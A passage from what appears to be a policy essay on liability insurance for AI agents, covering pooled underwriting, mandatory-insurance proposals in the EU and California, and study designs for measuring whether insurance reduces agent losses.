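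Trout would first encourage developers to form a mutual. If they did not, the government could make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, like the malpractice pool in Massachusetts. This would make cover available, but the association would still not know what to charge. If it charged too little, the member insurers would bear the loss and might pass it on to their other customers.

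In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. In its AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, the European Commission promised only to review the idea. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. More recently, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could license advanced AI developers only if they had a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover.

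### How to measure the effect

To find out whether insured agents cause fewer or smaller losses, researchers would need the same records for insured and uninsured agents. These would cover each agent's work, permissions and model version, the number and value of its actions, and every loss, however small. Claims data alone would be misleading, because a good lawyer can reduce claims without reducing harm, and uninsured firms file no insurance claims. Bank records of mistaken payments would be harder to distort than claims data.

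Comparing insured and uninsured firms also could not show whether insurance made firms safer or safer firms were more likely to be insured. An insurer could test its prevention work by choosing at random which new customers receive inspections and discounts for safeguards, and giving the rest ordinary cover. Researchers could test the effect of having insurance at all if a law required it only above a threshold. For example, if deployers had to insure once their agents moved more than $1 million a month, researchers could compare firms just above and just below that amount, before and after the law took effect.

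The random test would need many agents. Suppose ordinary cover produces one claim per 100 agent-years, and inspections and discounts reduce that by 30%, as they did among the monitored drivers. The insurer would need about 15,000 agent-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if all claims were independent. If it counted wrong payments instead, and these were 50 times as common as claims, about 300 agent-years in each group would be enough. But a fall in small errors would not prove that large losses had become rarer.
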